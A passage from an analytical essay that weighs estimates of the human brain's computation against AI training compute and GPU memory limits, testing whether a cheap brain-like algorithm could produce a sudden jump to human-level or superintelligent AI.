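| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10^14, or four to fourteen orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end of this range to ten because fourteen seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap.

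The physical constraints include signals that travel slowly across the brain and synapses that change only in response to nearby activity, whereas the standard method for training an artificial network can adjust every connection according to the error in the final output. The figure for human variation rests on a rough estimate that doubling a person's lifetime computation would add about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would correspond to a factor of ten.

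None of the seven factors contains a brain compute estimate, because each measures an improvement on human learning, however much compute that learning takes. Even if the brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, which would make it less efficient than AI, the table of gaps shows room for software to improve by two to eight orders of magnitude. Someone could believe in a large algorithmic overhang without deciding how much compute the brain uses.

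But the brain, which is the best evidence for the argument, doesn't support this version of it. It shows only that a learner can be as efficient as the brain, and nobody has an example of one that is 10,000 times more efficient. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge "a fair amount of guesswork" in this part of their estimate. The largest gain in training efficiency they could cite was a factor of 100 in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. This is only weak evidence against them, because it measures the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed ability, and they are estimating how much more able a model could become with the same compute. They expect the compute needed for a fixed ability to stop falling sooner, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

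Much of the improvement also requires no new algorithm. Three of the seven factors concern data, which developers can select and improve for the methods they already have. A fourth, coordination, helps a group of trained AIs work together. The other three concern how the learner works. They multiply to between 27 and 30,000, or about 1.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, and a single discovery would be unlikely to deliver all of that improvement.

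### Is the brain short of data?

The largest single factor is the saving from more data. The argument for it uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 study of its language model Chinchilla. The formula predicts a model's error, L, from its number of connections, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. For a fixed amount of compute, the best choice is about 20 tokens per connection.

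Davidson and Houlden treat the brain as a network with 10^14 connections, one per synapse, that receives one data point per second for thirty years, or 10^9 in total. That is one data point for every 100,000 connections. If the formula applied to brains, a much smaller network with more data could do equally well with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation, according to Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote code for the calculation.

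Anyone can repeat the calculation with the constants in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), where A is 477.82, B is 2143.62, α is 0.3473 and β is 0.3672:

1. For 10^14 connections, the second term is 477.82 ÷ (10^14)^0.3473 ≈ 0.007.
2. For 10^9 data points, the third term is 2143.62 ÷ (10^9)^0.3672 ≈ 1.06. Nearly all the avoidable error therefore comes from a shortage of data.
3. The cheapest network with the same total error has about 2.9 × 10^8 connections and trains on 7 × 10^9 data points.
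4. Training compute is proportional to connections times data points. The product is 10^23 for the brain and about 2 × 10^18 for the smaller network, a saving of about 49,000 times, or 4.7 orders of magnitude.

The third step can also be used to test whether the formula applies to brains. It implies that a person learns no more in thirty years than a language model with 290 million connections learns from 7 billion tokens of text. GPT-3 had 600 times as many connections and over 40 times as much text, yet it could not do a researcher's job. People may be no better than a small model at guessing the next word of a web page, which is what the formula measures, but they are far better at research, the ability that Davidson and Houlden want to compare. The formula badly underestimates the brain's research ability, so it's a poor guide to how much that ability would improve with more data.

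Patel reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, arguing that the brain's size cannot explain how little data people need. Larger models need less data, but he calculates that under the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large model would reduce the need only about tenfold. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate DeepMind's result, corrected the formula's data exponent, β, from 0.2849 to 0.3658. The greatest possible reduction is 8.5-fold with the original exponents and 7-fold with the corrected ones. People learn from tens of thousands of times less text, so Patel concludes that they are on a different scaling curve.

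People also disagree about how to count the brain's data. Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. With 10^11 data points instead of 10^9, the calculated saving falls from 49,000 to about 440. Cannell estimates that the eyes deliver 10^16 bits in thirty years, ten times what he thinks the synapses can store, so by his count the brain has no shortage of data. But people born blind or deaf grow up just as intelligent, so most of this sensory data may contribute little to general ability.

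The formula isn't very reliable at this scale even for artificial networks. A brain with 10^14 connections would be about 1,400 times the size of Chinchilla, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that more flexible methods fit DeepMind's original data better than the formula. Davidson and Houlden allow for a different scaling law in brains by starting their range at a factor of 10. More data would probably help a brain somewhat, but the factor of 100,000 at the top of the range has little support.

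### Language areas compared with GPT-3

A whole brain does much that a language model doesn't, so it is fairer to compare the model with the parts of the brain that specialise in language, which make up about a tenth of the cortex. Cannell and Byrnes both tried this with GPT-3, which was a natural choice at the time.

Cannell estimated that the language areas run at 10^13 FLOP/s, or 10^22 FLOP over 10^9 seconds. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 30 times as much. He considered the two fairly close and suggested that the brain probably gives up some computational efficiency to learn from less data.

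Byrnes's comparison of GPT-3 with a thought that occupies a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds favours GPT-3. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times his estimate for the equivalent step in GPT-3. But his GPT-3 estimate is too low, because he meant it to include learning from the text as well as reading it. Reading and learning together take about 10^12 FLOP per token at the usual 6 FLOP per connection, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three.

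The two results are compatible. In 10^9 seconds, a person has time for about 3 × 10^9 thoughts of this length, while GPT-3 processed 3 × 10^11 tokens. GPT-3 used a third as much compute per step but took a hundred times as many steps, which gives Cannell's ratio of about 30. If the figures are right, GPT-3's inefficiency came entirely from the number of examples it needed.

The figures are shaky, however. In a 2022 table, Cannell put the language areas at 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^22. The higher figure includes the extra arithmetic a conventional chip would need to imitate a brain in which most connections are idle at any moment. By that estimate, GPT-3 used only a third as much computation as the language areas. GPT-3 also understood language less well than an adult does, so correcting for performance would widen the gap in either case.

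Newer models have made the comparison obsolete. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year, the low end of published estimates, they would have closed a 30-fold gap at GPT-3's level in about three years. The leading models have also learned to write software and interpret images, which in people involves much more of the brain than the language areas. The 10^22 FLOP for language is therefore too narrow a baseline for Astra, whose nearly 10^27 FLOP is almost 100,000 times as much. With Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, the ratio is almost 10,000, and it is again uncertain how much to correct it for differences in performance.

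### Three explanations for the size of training runs

By most plausible estimates, the largest training runs used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, yet the models still can't do everything a person can. There are three main explanations.

**AI algorithms are much worse than the brain's.** Epoch AI estimates that a person's learning takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Leading AI systems use more computation and far more data, so they would already be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's. Epoch AI concludes that the brain must have important algorithmic advantages. The sudden-jump argument depends on this explanation. But Epoch AI adds that some of the brain's many algorithms are no better than their AI counterparts.

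**AI is already about as capable as you would expect from its training compute.** Cannell proposed in 2022 that the intelligence of well-designed brains and networks depends mainly on the total computation they use in learning. He estimated this at 10^11 operations for a roundworm, 10^17 for a honey bee, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a person. GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, falls between the raven and the person. He sees the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that is larger and learns over a longer childhood, with no secret algorithm. He predicted from the growth of training compute that AI would become as capable as people between 2026 and 2032.

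**The brain does more computation than most estimates suggest.** If it runs at 10^18 FLOP/s or more, no known training run has used as much computation as a person's brain does while growing up. AI models' weaknesses would then need no special explanation, because the models haven't had a full lifetime of learning.

Cannell's ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers fourteen orders of magnitude. An AI method 100 times less efficient than the brain would barely change the order, and a simple count of neurons would rank the animals similarly. Astra used nearly 100 times Cannell's figure for a human brain, so on his model compute should no longer limit it. He acknowledged that scaling might not be enough without some new algorithmic ideas.

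AI models beat experts at some tasks and struggle with others that any teenager can do. This pattern helps to separate the explanations, because models that were only short of computation should lag behind people fairly evenly. Epoch AI explains the unevenness by evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement but very little time to improve mathematics or programming. On this account, the brain's algorithms are much better than AI's for the old skills and perhaps no better for the new ones. Epoch AI expects AI to automate the abstract parts of scientific research, including AI research, relatively early. If so, the sudden-jump argument is weaker, because the brain's algorithmic advantage would be smallest in the work where a jump would matter most.

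People's ability to learn from few examples is the strongest evidence for a better algorithm, since larger models alone don't seem able to match it. But a brain could learn from little data and still use a lot of computation, by going over each experience many times. Learning from few examples is therefore compatible with the third explanation.

No single explanation fully accounts for recent progress. Learning speed on *EdgeBench* rose eightfold in 221 days. At the fivefold annual growth typical since 2020, training compute would have risen by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. Better methods or better data probably contributed the rest. Patel attributes most of AI's progress to data. He points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and argues that competitors can copy data through a public service much more easily than training techniques. If he is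 right, developers have been using data to make up for a poor learning algorithm without improving it much, and the efficiency gap for learning new tasks may be as wide as ever.

An experiment could test this more directly. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, even models designed to learn from that little text rarely match models trained on much more. A developer could train such a model on the same text with as much computation as the largest training runs use. If it learned language as well as a child does, then computation can replace data, and the brain might also be making up for limited data with a high rate of computation. If it failed, and a new algorithm later succeeded with 10^23 FLOP, the brain's advantage would turn out to be its algorithm.

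## Whether existing chips could run a brain-like algorithm at that cost

An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, can perform about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to the 10^14 that Byrnes considers more than enough for a human-level AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% probability that a single PC with this card could run such an AI at human speed, once researchers have known the algorithm for about three years. Cannell replied in the comments that it would take about 100 cards. They roughly agree on how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second, but disagree about how well a graphics chip could handle them.

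### Idle synapses and distant memory

Graphics chips (GPUs) reach their top speed only when they multiply large tables of numbers. In an artificial network, one of these tables holds the strength of every connection between two layers, and most of its entries matter. The brain is much sparser, because most pairs of nearby neurons have no connection and most neurons are silent at any given moment. A GPU can represent these gaps as zeros, but multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Skipping the zeros means looking up scattered memory addresses, which the chip does much more slowly.

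Cannell estimates the cost of the dense version as follows:

- About 10^14 synapses each receive about one spike per second, for 10^14 useful operations per second.
- At most about a tenth of the possible local connections in the cortex exist, so the full table has at least 10^15 entries.
- Updating the whole table 100 times a second takes 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The other problem is fetching data from memory. A GPU keeps most of its data on separate memory chips and has to fetch each number before using it. According to Cannell, GPUs in 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second. To run at full speed, a program has to use each byte it fetches about 1,000 times. Language models come closer to this because developers can process many pieces of text at once with the same connection strengths. A single simulated brain has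 one stream of experience and uses a synapse's strength once per spike. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 spikes per second require fetching 10^14 bytes per second, which is why Cannell estimates that the simulation would need 100 GPUs. A real brain avoids the problem because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it.

The estimate of a hundred cards is for a program that fetches only the synapses that receive a spike, whereas the 10^17 FLOP/s figure is for one that processes every synapse. A program that fetched every synapse at every step would need 10^17 bytes per second of memory bandwidth, which would take 100,000 cards. The estimate also leaves out storage. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes (TB), but a hundred cards with 24 gigabytes (GB) each hold only 2.4 TB.

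A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post also found that memory would be a tighter limit than computing speed. He assumed 68 trillion synapses, each updated 1,000 times a second. By his count, 17 data-centre GPUs could do the arithmetic at full speed, but storing the network in memory would take about 960, costing perhaps $50 million in total.

### Whether the program has to store every synapse

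Byrnes thinks a program could do without most of this memory, because an adult has learned only about 10 GB of information. He gets this figure from GPT-3:

1. Compressed, GPT-3 might take up 100 GB.
2. It probably holds 100 times as much vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge as any person, so a person's share is about 1 GB.
3. That kind of knowledge occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex holds about 10 GB.

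Ten gigabytes is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. An RTX 4090 could read all of it a hundred times a second, but might not need to. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests to Byrnes that most memories are inactive at any moment and a program could skip them.

He suggests some possible reasons why the brain would use so many synapses to store so little. Without weight sharing, the visual cortex apparently has to learn to detect edges separately in hundreds of thousands of places. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the total, and he admits he has no equally neat explanation for the rest. One possibility is that a single working connection requires a group of ten synapses on one dendrite, with similar groups on neighbouring neurons.

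A commenter objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion, since his estimate works only if a 2022 language model already stores everything that human-level language requires. Byrnes replied that the commenter was doing the same in holding that a large capacity is important. Both seem to be right. Nobody knows how much memory a machine needs to learn like a person, since no such machine has been built.

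Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, provide some outside evidence on how much a person could have learned. They estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits per second. Over 10^9 seconds, that is a little over 1 GB, well within Byrnes's estimate. But they also note that the senses gather at least a billion bits per second. If the brain retained even a millionth of that, it would accumulate over 100 GB in the same time.

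Byrnes corrected his estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might compress to 3 GB, but Peek also learned phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB and kept his 75%. An AI that needed the full 100 GB would require five RTX 4090s instead of one.

His other correction, which matters more for the sudden-jump argument, is that a network may need far more capacity while it learns than its finished knowledge takes up. Developers often get better results by training a large network and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes suggests that the extra capacity is used to track a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. He thinks this is relevant to less than 1% of spikes and would rarely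 slow down a finished AI. But the sudden-jump argument requires someone to train the AI first, and 100 GB could be far too little for that.

Cannell's main reply is that compression increases the computation needed. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but computing a single point requires running the whole network. A lookup table takes much more space but gives the answer in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain resembles the lookup table and a language model resembles the small network, so shrinking the brain's 10^14 synapses to 10 GB would greatly increase the FLOP needed.

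Byrnes answers that if that were true, the brain should get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but his rough comparison favours GPT-3. His answer is reasonable for running an AI but weaker for training one, because GPT-3 needed about a hundred times as many training steps as a person has time for thoughts.

Cannell also cites experiments in which activity inside language models predicts activity in the brain's language areas. He concludes that both perform mostly the same computation, though the brain uses a larger and sparser network. Byrnes doubts that such experiments can show this. If the visual cortex were a convolutional network, which uses weight sharing, scientists who knew only about networks without weight sharing would still find similar features in similar layers. They would then wrongly conclude that the cortex was the kind of network they knew.

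Cannell's estimate is convincing for a program that copies the brain's network and stores one number per synapse. He and Byrnes disagree about whether a brain-like algorithm has to do that. Byrnes says one of the likelier ways he himself could be badly wrong is that he should have counted synapses, in which case an AI would need 10 to 100 TB.

### Chips from 2025 and 2026

Newer chips have reduced the number needed on either view. The RTX 5090, which replaced the 4090 in 2025, has 32 GB of memory and can read up to 1.8 TB per second from it, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*. For data centres, NVIDIA now sells the Rubin GPU, which has 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second. When NVIDIA announced the chip, the hardware news site Wccftech reported a bandwidth of 22 TB per second, 2.8 times that of the previous generation.

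Some chips put memory beside the arithmetic, which is closer to how the brain works. The Groq 3 LPU, which NVIDIA offers alongside Rubin, fetches about 80 terabytes per second but holds only about 500 megabytes, according to the trade blog Hashrate Index.

| Chip | Chips to fetch 10^14 bytes per second | Chips to hold 10^14 synapses at one byte each | Chips to hold 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 100 | 4,200 | 5 |
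| RTX 5090 | 56 | 3,100 | 4 |
| Rubin GPU | 6 | 350 | 1 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 2 | 200,000 | 200 |

For a program that keeps every synapse, storing the data is now a much tighter limit than fetching it. The Groq chip's usefulness therefore depends heavily on which memory estimate is right. If 100 GB is enough, a few hundred of these chips could read through all of that data 160,000 times a second, but they are close to useless if the program needs every synapse.

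Large AI companies can afford either. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs has 12 million GB of GPU memory and can read 8 × 10^17 bytes per second from it. That is enough memory for 120 separate networks of 10^14 synapses and enough bandwidth for 8,000. So if the brain's compute is estimated at 10^14 FLOP/s, Cannell and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether people outside these companies could also run the AI. Byrnes cares about this because governments would find it much harder to control an AI that runs on a gaming PC.

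The imbalance that Cannell describes persists. A Rubin GPU can perform 1.75 × 10^16 low-precision FLOP/s, and a program has to use each byte it loads from memory about 900 times to keep the GPU busy.

### Thirty years of experience in three months

Even with enough chips, an AI that learned at human speed would take about 30 years to get through 10^9 seconds of experience. To finish in three months, developers would have to run it about 120 times faster than a person, or divide the experience among many copies and merge what they learn.

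In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes uses AlphaStar for comparison, which DeepMind trained with 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At the same pace, training a brain-like algorithm with 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, and the algorithm would have to process about 80 seconds of experience every second. But AlphaStar learned from many games at once, and Byrnes acknowledges that the comparison holds only if a brain-like algorithm is as easy to run in parallel.

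A single fast learner might run into limits on communication between chips. On the benchmark AI Impacts used to estimate the brain's communication, the fastest supercomputer in 2021 performed about 10^14 steps per second. That is within the range AI Impacts gives for the brain, which suggests the learner would run at close to a person's speed. But Byrnes points out that most signals in the brain travel short distances. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, he estimates that only 8 × 10^9 to 1.6 × 10^11 signals per second would pass between chips. Running 120 times faster would raise that to between 10^12 and 2 × 10^13, still below the 2021 record. A different way of counting the fibres raised his estimate about 17-fold, and the high end would then exceed the record.

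Fetching data could be a bigger obstacle. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can fetch 1.4 × 10^15 bytes per second. If the program fetches only the synapses that receive a spike, it needs nine racks to run 120 times faster than a person. If it fetches the full table, including zeros, 100 times per simulated second, it needs about 8,600 racks, or 620,000 GPUs, to run at the same speed.

If 120 copies learned in parallel at human speed and shared one set of synapse strengths, the chips could fetch each strength once and use it for all the copies. This would cut the number of GPUs needed from 620,000 to about 5,000. But copies that learn independently each change their own strengths, so developers would have to merge the changes often to keep the strengths the same.

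It is unclear whether a brain-like learner would allow this. In a discussion under his post, Byrnes imagined ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one reads about trucks, another watches a baking show and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. He expected a machine-learning engineer to say that everything the copies learned could then be combined into one model, because developers already train networks this way, but a biologist to disagree because brains never evolved to do it.

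A commenter found the biologist's answer unconvincing because animals can't copy and merge themselves whether or not their learning algorithms would permit it, so their failure to do so is no evidence either way. He argued that each experience gives a learner only a noisy indication of how to change, and that averaging over many experiences should make the change more reliable. His example was an image-recognition network that needed 117,000 updates when each used a small sample of the data, but only 3,000 when each used all of it.

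Byrnes took a position in between. Some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponents, and he didn't know how far parallel learning could shorten the 30 years. If 10% of the experience has to come in order, that part takes three years at human speed, however many copies the developers run. To finish in three months, they would have to run it at least 12 times faster than a person. The image network's 39-fold reduction is encouraging, but it came from an ordinary deep network, and supporters of the sudden-jump argument think the brain learns differently.

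Some experience may also be impossible to speed up, because a robot can't practise handling objects 120 times faster than the objects move. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual environments to supply nearly all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end.

Training time is only part of the delay. Byrnes guesses that developers would need three to six years to build good software and hardware support for a very different algorithm, and then as few as one or two full-length training runs. While they were building that support, the algorithm would probably run inefficiently on existing chips.

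### Adding a hardware penalty to the break-even estimate

The hardware penalty is the number of ordinary training operations a chip could perform in the time it takes to do one operation of the brain-like algorithm. In Cannell's example, an RTX 4090 processes 10^12 synapses per second but could perform 10^14 to 10^15 dense arithmetic operations in the same time, so the penalty is 100 to 1,000. It might be 10 or less if many copies of the algorithm share each number the chip fetches from memory, or if the algorithm stores far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses.

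To include it, divide the usual break-even estimate, training compute over learning time, by the penalty:

Break-even estimate = *C* ÷ (*T* × penalty)

The result is the highest brain speed, in FLOP/s, at which a developer could run a lifetime of learning on GPUs for the price of the training run. The last column applies Grok 4's price, about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, to a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

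| Hardware penalty | Break-even, Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | Break-even, GPT-6 Astra (nearly 10^27 FLOP) | Cost of one lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^17 | 10^18 | $1 million |
| 10 | 5 × 10^16 | 10^17 | $10 million |
| 100 | 5 × 10^15 | 10^16 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^14 | 10^15 | $1 billion |

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as one lifetime of learning. But if GPUs ran the brain's algorithm 1,000 times less efficiently than they run deep learning, running one lifetime of learning on them would cost twice as much as training Grok 4. So even if the brain's algorithm needs far less compute than deep learning, it might not save any money on chips designed for deep learning.

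The penalty applies only to brain estimates that count useful operations, such as Carlsmith's count of spikes. Cannell's 10^17 FLOP/s and Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking-network estimate already include idle synapses, so multiplying either by 1,000 would count those synapses twice. Byrnes's proposed discount of 100 would cancel a penalty of 100 and return the break-even estimate for Grok 4 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

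## Which brain estimates the sudden-jump argument needs

The highest brain estimate compatible with the sudden-jump argument depends on who is supposed to make the jump and with what hardware. If the jump happens on a gaming PC, the estimate can't be much above 10^14 FLOP/s. If a leading AI company makes it with all the compute of its largest training run, the limit is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A few versions of the argument use no brain estimate, but without one, the brain is no longer evidence that an algorithm needing little compute exists.

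### Byrnes's 2025 argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without a smarter being assigning them tasks. Byrnes expects that language models will never do this on their own, however much more training and software they are given. In his view, AI companies are making up for the missing core with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

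Byrnes points to the human cortex as proof that the core exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes believes that they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. He reasons that none is complete and correct, because a programmer could turn such a theory into a simulation that sees, talks and invents things, and the existing simulations are toys. For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, he points to the whole brain instead. Its design fits in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

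None of this involves a brain compute estimate, but Byrnes needs one when he says how little compute the new AI would need. He thinks a single gaming GPU is enough to run a human-level AI, and he guesses that the same GPU could also train it from scratch. He also expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than language models took in 2022. His example from that year, GPT-4, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new AI would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

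Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes thinks researchers would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The AI 2027 scenario, which assumes that language models will lead to superintelligence, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks it would take two years at most, and that a single training run might go from the first impressive results to superintelligence within a week. He thinks this could happen without the AI improving itself.

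The claim is narrower than it sounds, because Byrnes counts the new AI as "impressive" only once it does valuable intellectual work that language models can't already do more cheaply. Getting that far may take a long time, and he thinks superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away. Better language models raise this bar, which makes it more likely that only a little work remains once the new AI passes it, but also reduces how far the new AI would leap ahead of existing AI.

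A commenter objected that several rival network designs, including RWKV and Mamba, perform only about as well as the transformer, the standard design for language models. He thought this suggested that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck might come from the approach they all share. This reply is reasonable, since developers train all these networks in much the same way on much the same text, and a very different learner might not have the same limits.

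The existence of people proves that some algorithm can produce human intelligence, and the size of the genome suggests that the algorithm can be described fairly briefly. But a short program can take any amount of computation to run, so an estimate of how much this algorithm needs depends on the estimate of the brain's compute.

### The largest brain estimate for each version

The limit for training is the break-even estimate for the available compute, and the limit for running the finished AI at human speed is the speed of the hardware.

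| Version of the argument | Compute available | Largest brain estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming GPU trains the AI in a year | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 × 10^13 |
| One gaming GPU runs the AI at human speed | about 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^14 |
| A small laboratory trains it for $1 million to $10 million | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| A leading company trains it with Grok 4's compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^17 |

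The top row generously assumes that the card performs nearly 10^15 low-precision operations per second all year. Every row assumes that chips run the new algorithm as efficiently as they run deep learning. If they ran it less efficiently, the limits would be lower.

Byrnes's training figure requires a lower brain estimate than his figure for running the AI does. His 2 × 10^22 FLOP, spread over 10^9 seconds, allows at most 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, the AI would have to reach adult ability from a little over six years of experience. Byrnes expects to train the AI at least 100 times faster than a person grows up, but running the algorithm faster or in parallel doesn't reduce the FLOP needed. He also expects to save computation by cutting out human inefficiencies, but he doesn't say how much.

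In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s rather than a single gaming card, which would still be cheap and nearly impossible for a government to track. Ten H100s at full speed could perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he suggests for training. In a year they could perform 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which raises the limit to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

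If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough, the versions of the argument that rely on gaming cards fail, but a small laboratory could still train the AI. At 10^17, only the version in which a leading company trains the AI still works, because one lifetime of learning would cost about $100 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, which makes him pessimistic about regulation. If a training run cost $100 million, far fewer groups could do it, and governments could hope to find them.

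### Copies on a large cluster

Training an AI that matches one person wouldn't change much if the developer had only enough compute to run one copy. The number of copies it could run also depends on the brain estimate. Davidson and Houlden's imaginary AI company has 10^21 FLOP/s, equal to about a million H100s at full speed. Cannell estimated in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that all the world's high-end AI chips together could then do about that much. Lee's forecast for Microsoft's Wisconsin site implies about twice as much in one place by the end of 2027.

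Dividing 10^21 by the brain estimate gives the number of human-speed copies. The last column shows how long the cluster would take to do one lifetime of learning if the work could be divided perfectly, which it probably can't.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Human-speed copies | Time for one lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 million | 10 seconds |
| 10^15 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 10^17 | 10,000 | 28 hours |
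| 10^21 | 1 | 32 years |
| 10^25 | 0.0001 | 300,000 years |

If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, a single company could add the equivalent of a large country's workforce. At 10^17, a company with 1,000 researchers would have ten copies for each of them, enough to speed up AI research a great deal but too few to do much of the world's other work. At 10^18, it would have one copy per researcher, and that estimate is only slightly above the highest at which Grok 4's training compute would be enough to train the AI. So the jump stops mattering at about the same brain estimate at which a leading company could no longer train the AI.

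If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, a million chips would do the work of one person. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the same chips would need over a year to do the computation a brain does in an hour.

The cost per hour supports the same conclusion. The estimate for Grok 4 implies that an H100 costs about $2 an hour. A human-speed copy would cost $2 an hour if it needed 10^15 FLOP/s, $200 at 10^17 and $2 million at 10^21. At $200 an hour, an AI only as good as a person would replace only expensive professionals. Developers would have to make it better than people before it transformed much.

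Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs when the algorithm arrives. Every hundred million of them would need ten clusters of 10^21 FLOP/s if each AI uses 10^14 FLOP/s, as he estimates, and 10,000 such clusters if each uses 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Versions that use no brain estimate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has claimed that the right program could produce human-level intelligence on a 286, a 1980s PC, or on a home computer from 1995. A 286 executed roughly 10^6 instructions per second, and a good home computer in 1995 perhaps 10^8. Even the faster machine is 100,000 times slower than the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's range. On any published estimate, the brain can't be evidence for this claim, because the program would have to use far less compute than the brain does.

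In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell quotes and criticises two reasons Yudkowsky has given for expecting such programs to be possible. One is that a chip can carry out a billion sequential steps per second, while a neuron can carry out about 100. A fast serial machine can simulate a slow parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but a parallel machine can't always speed up a calculation whose steps depend on one another. Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled builder who can use long chains of steps should need fewer operations in total.

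The direction of this argument seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the saving is. Getting from 10^15 FLOP/s down to what a 1995 computer could do requires a ten-million-fold saving. Cannell answers that fast modern chips aren't really serial. They have around 100 billion transistors, and a program that executed one instruction at a time would leave nearly all of them idle. This is a good reason to expect AI on today's chips to stay parallel, as it has so far, but it is less relevant to a 1995 computer, which executed its instructions more or less one at a time.

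Yudkowsky's other reason is that biology is wasteful. Neurons pump thousands of ions across their membranes to be ready for the next spike, and he estimates that the brain uses half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computation. Cannell replies that a millionfold saving would leave about one electronvolt for each signal at a synapse, too little for reliable computation on any conventional machine. But this dispute is about energy per operation. Even if Yudkowsky is right about energy, a thinking program might need as many operations as the brain, in which case a 1995 computer would still be too slow.

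Storage is also a problem. A home computer in 1995 typically had a hard disk of a gigabyte or less, and Byrnes's low estimate for an adult's knowledge is 10 GB. The disk might have room for a program that could learn anything, but it couldn't store most of what an adult knows.

Some evidence for an undiscovered algorithm doesn't depend on a brain estimate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language can invent one together, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on text with no grammar would not. A commenter cited a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simulated agents, starting from random networks, developed their own symbols to communicate. Byrnes replied that those agents had almost nothing in common with language models, because they didn't learn by imitation. That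 is true, but the experiment suggests that the agents' need to communicate may matter as much as the learning algorithm. Neither example shows how much computation the brain's method uses.

### What a high brain estimate would show

If the brain's useful computation ran at 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning would take 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute. The brain would then no longer be an example of a learner that needs less computation than deep learning, and the sudden-jump argument would lose its main evidence.

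An overhang could still exist. In Carlsmith's analogy, finding a billion bricks in an old bridge doesn't mean that every bridge needs a billion. Language models do some expert work after training on far less than 10^30 FLOP, which suggests that AI may need less compute than the brain. But the case for an overhang would then depend on the pace of algorithmic progress and on guesses about how far software can improve on the brain.

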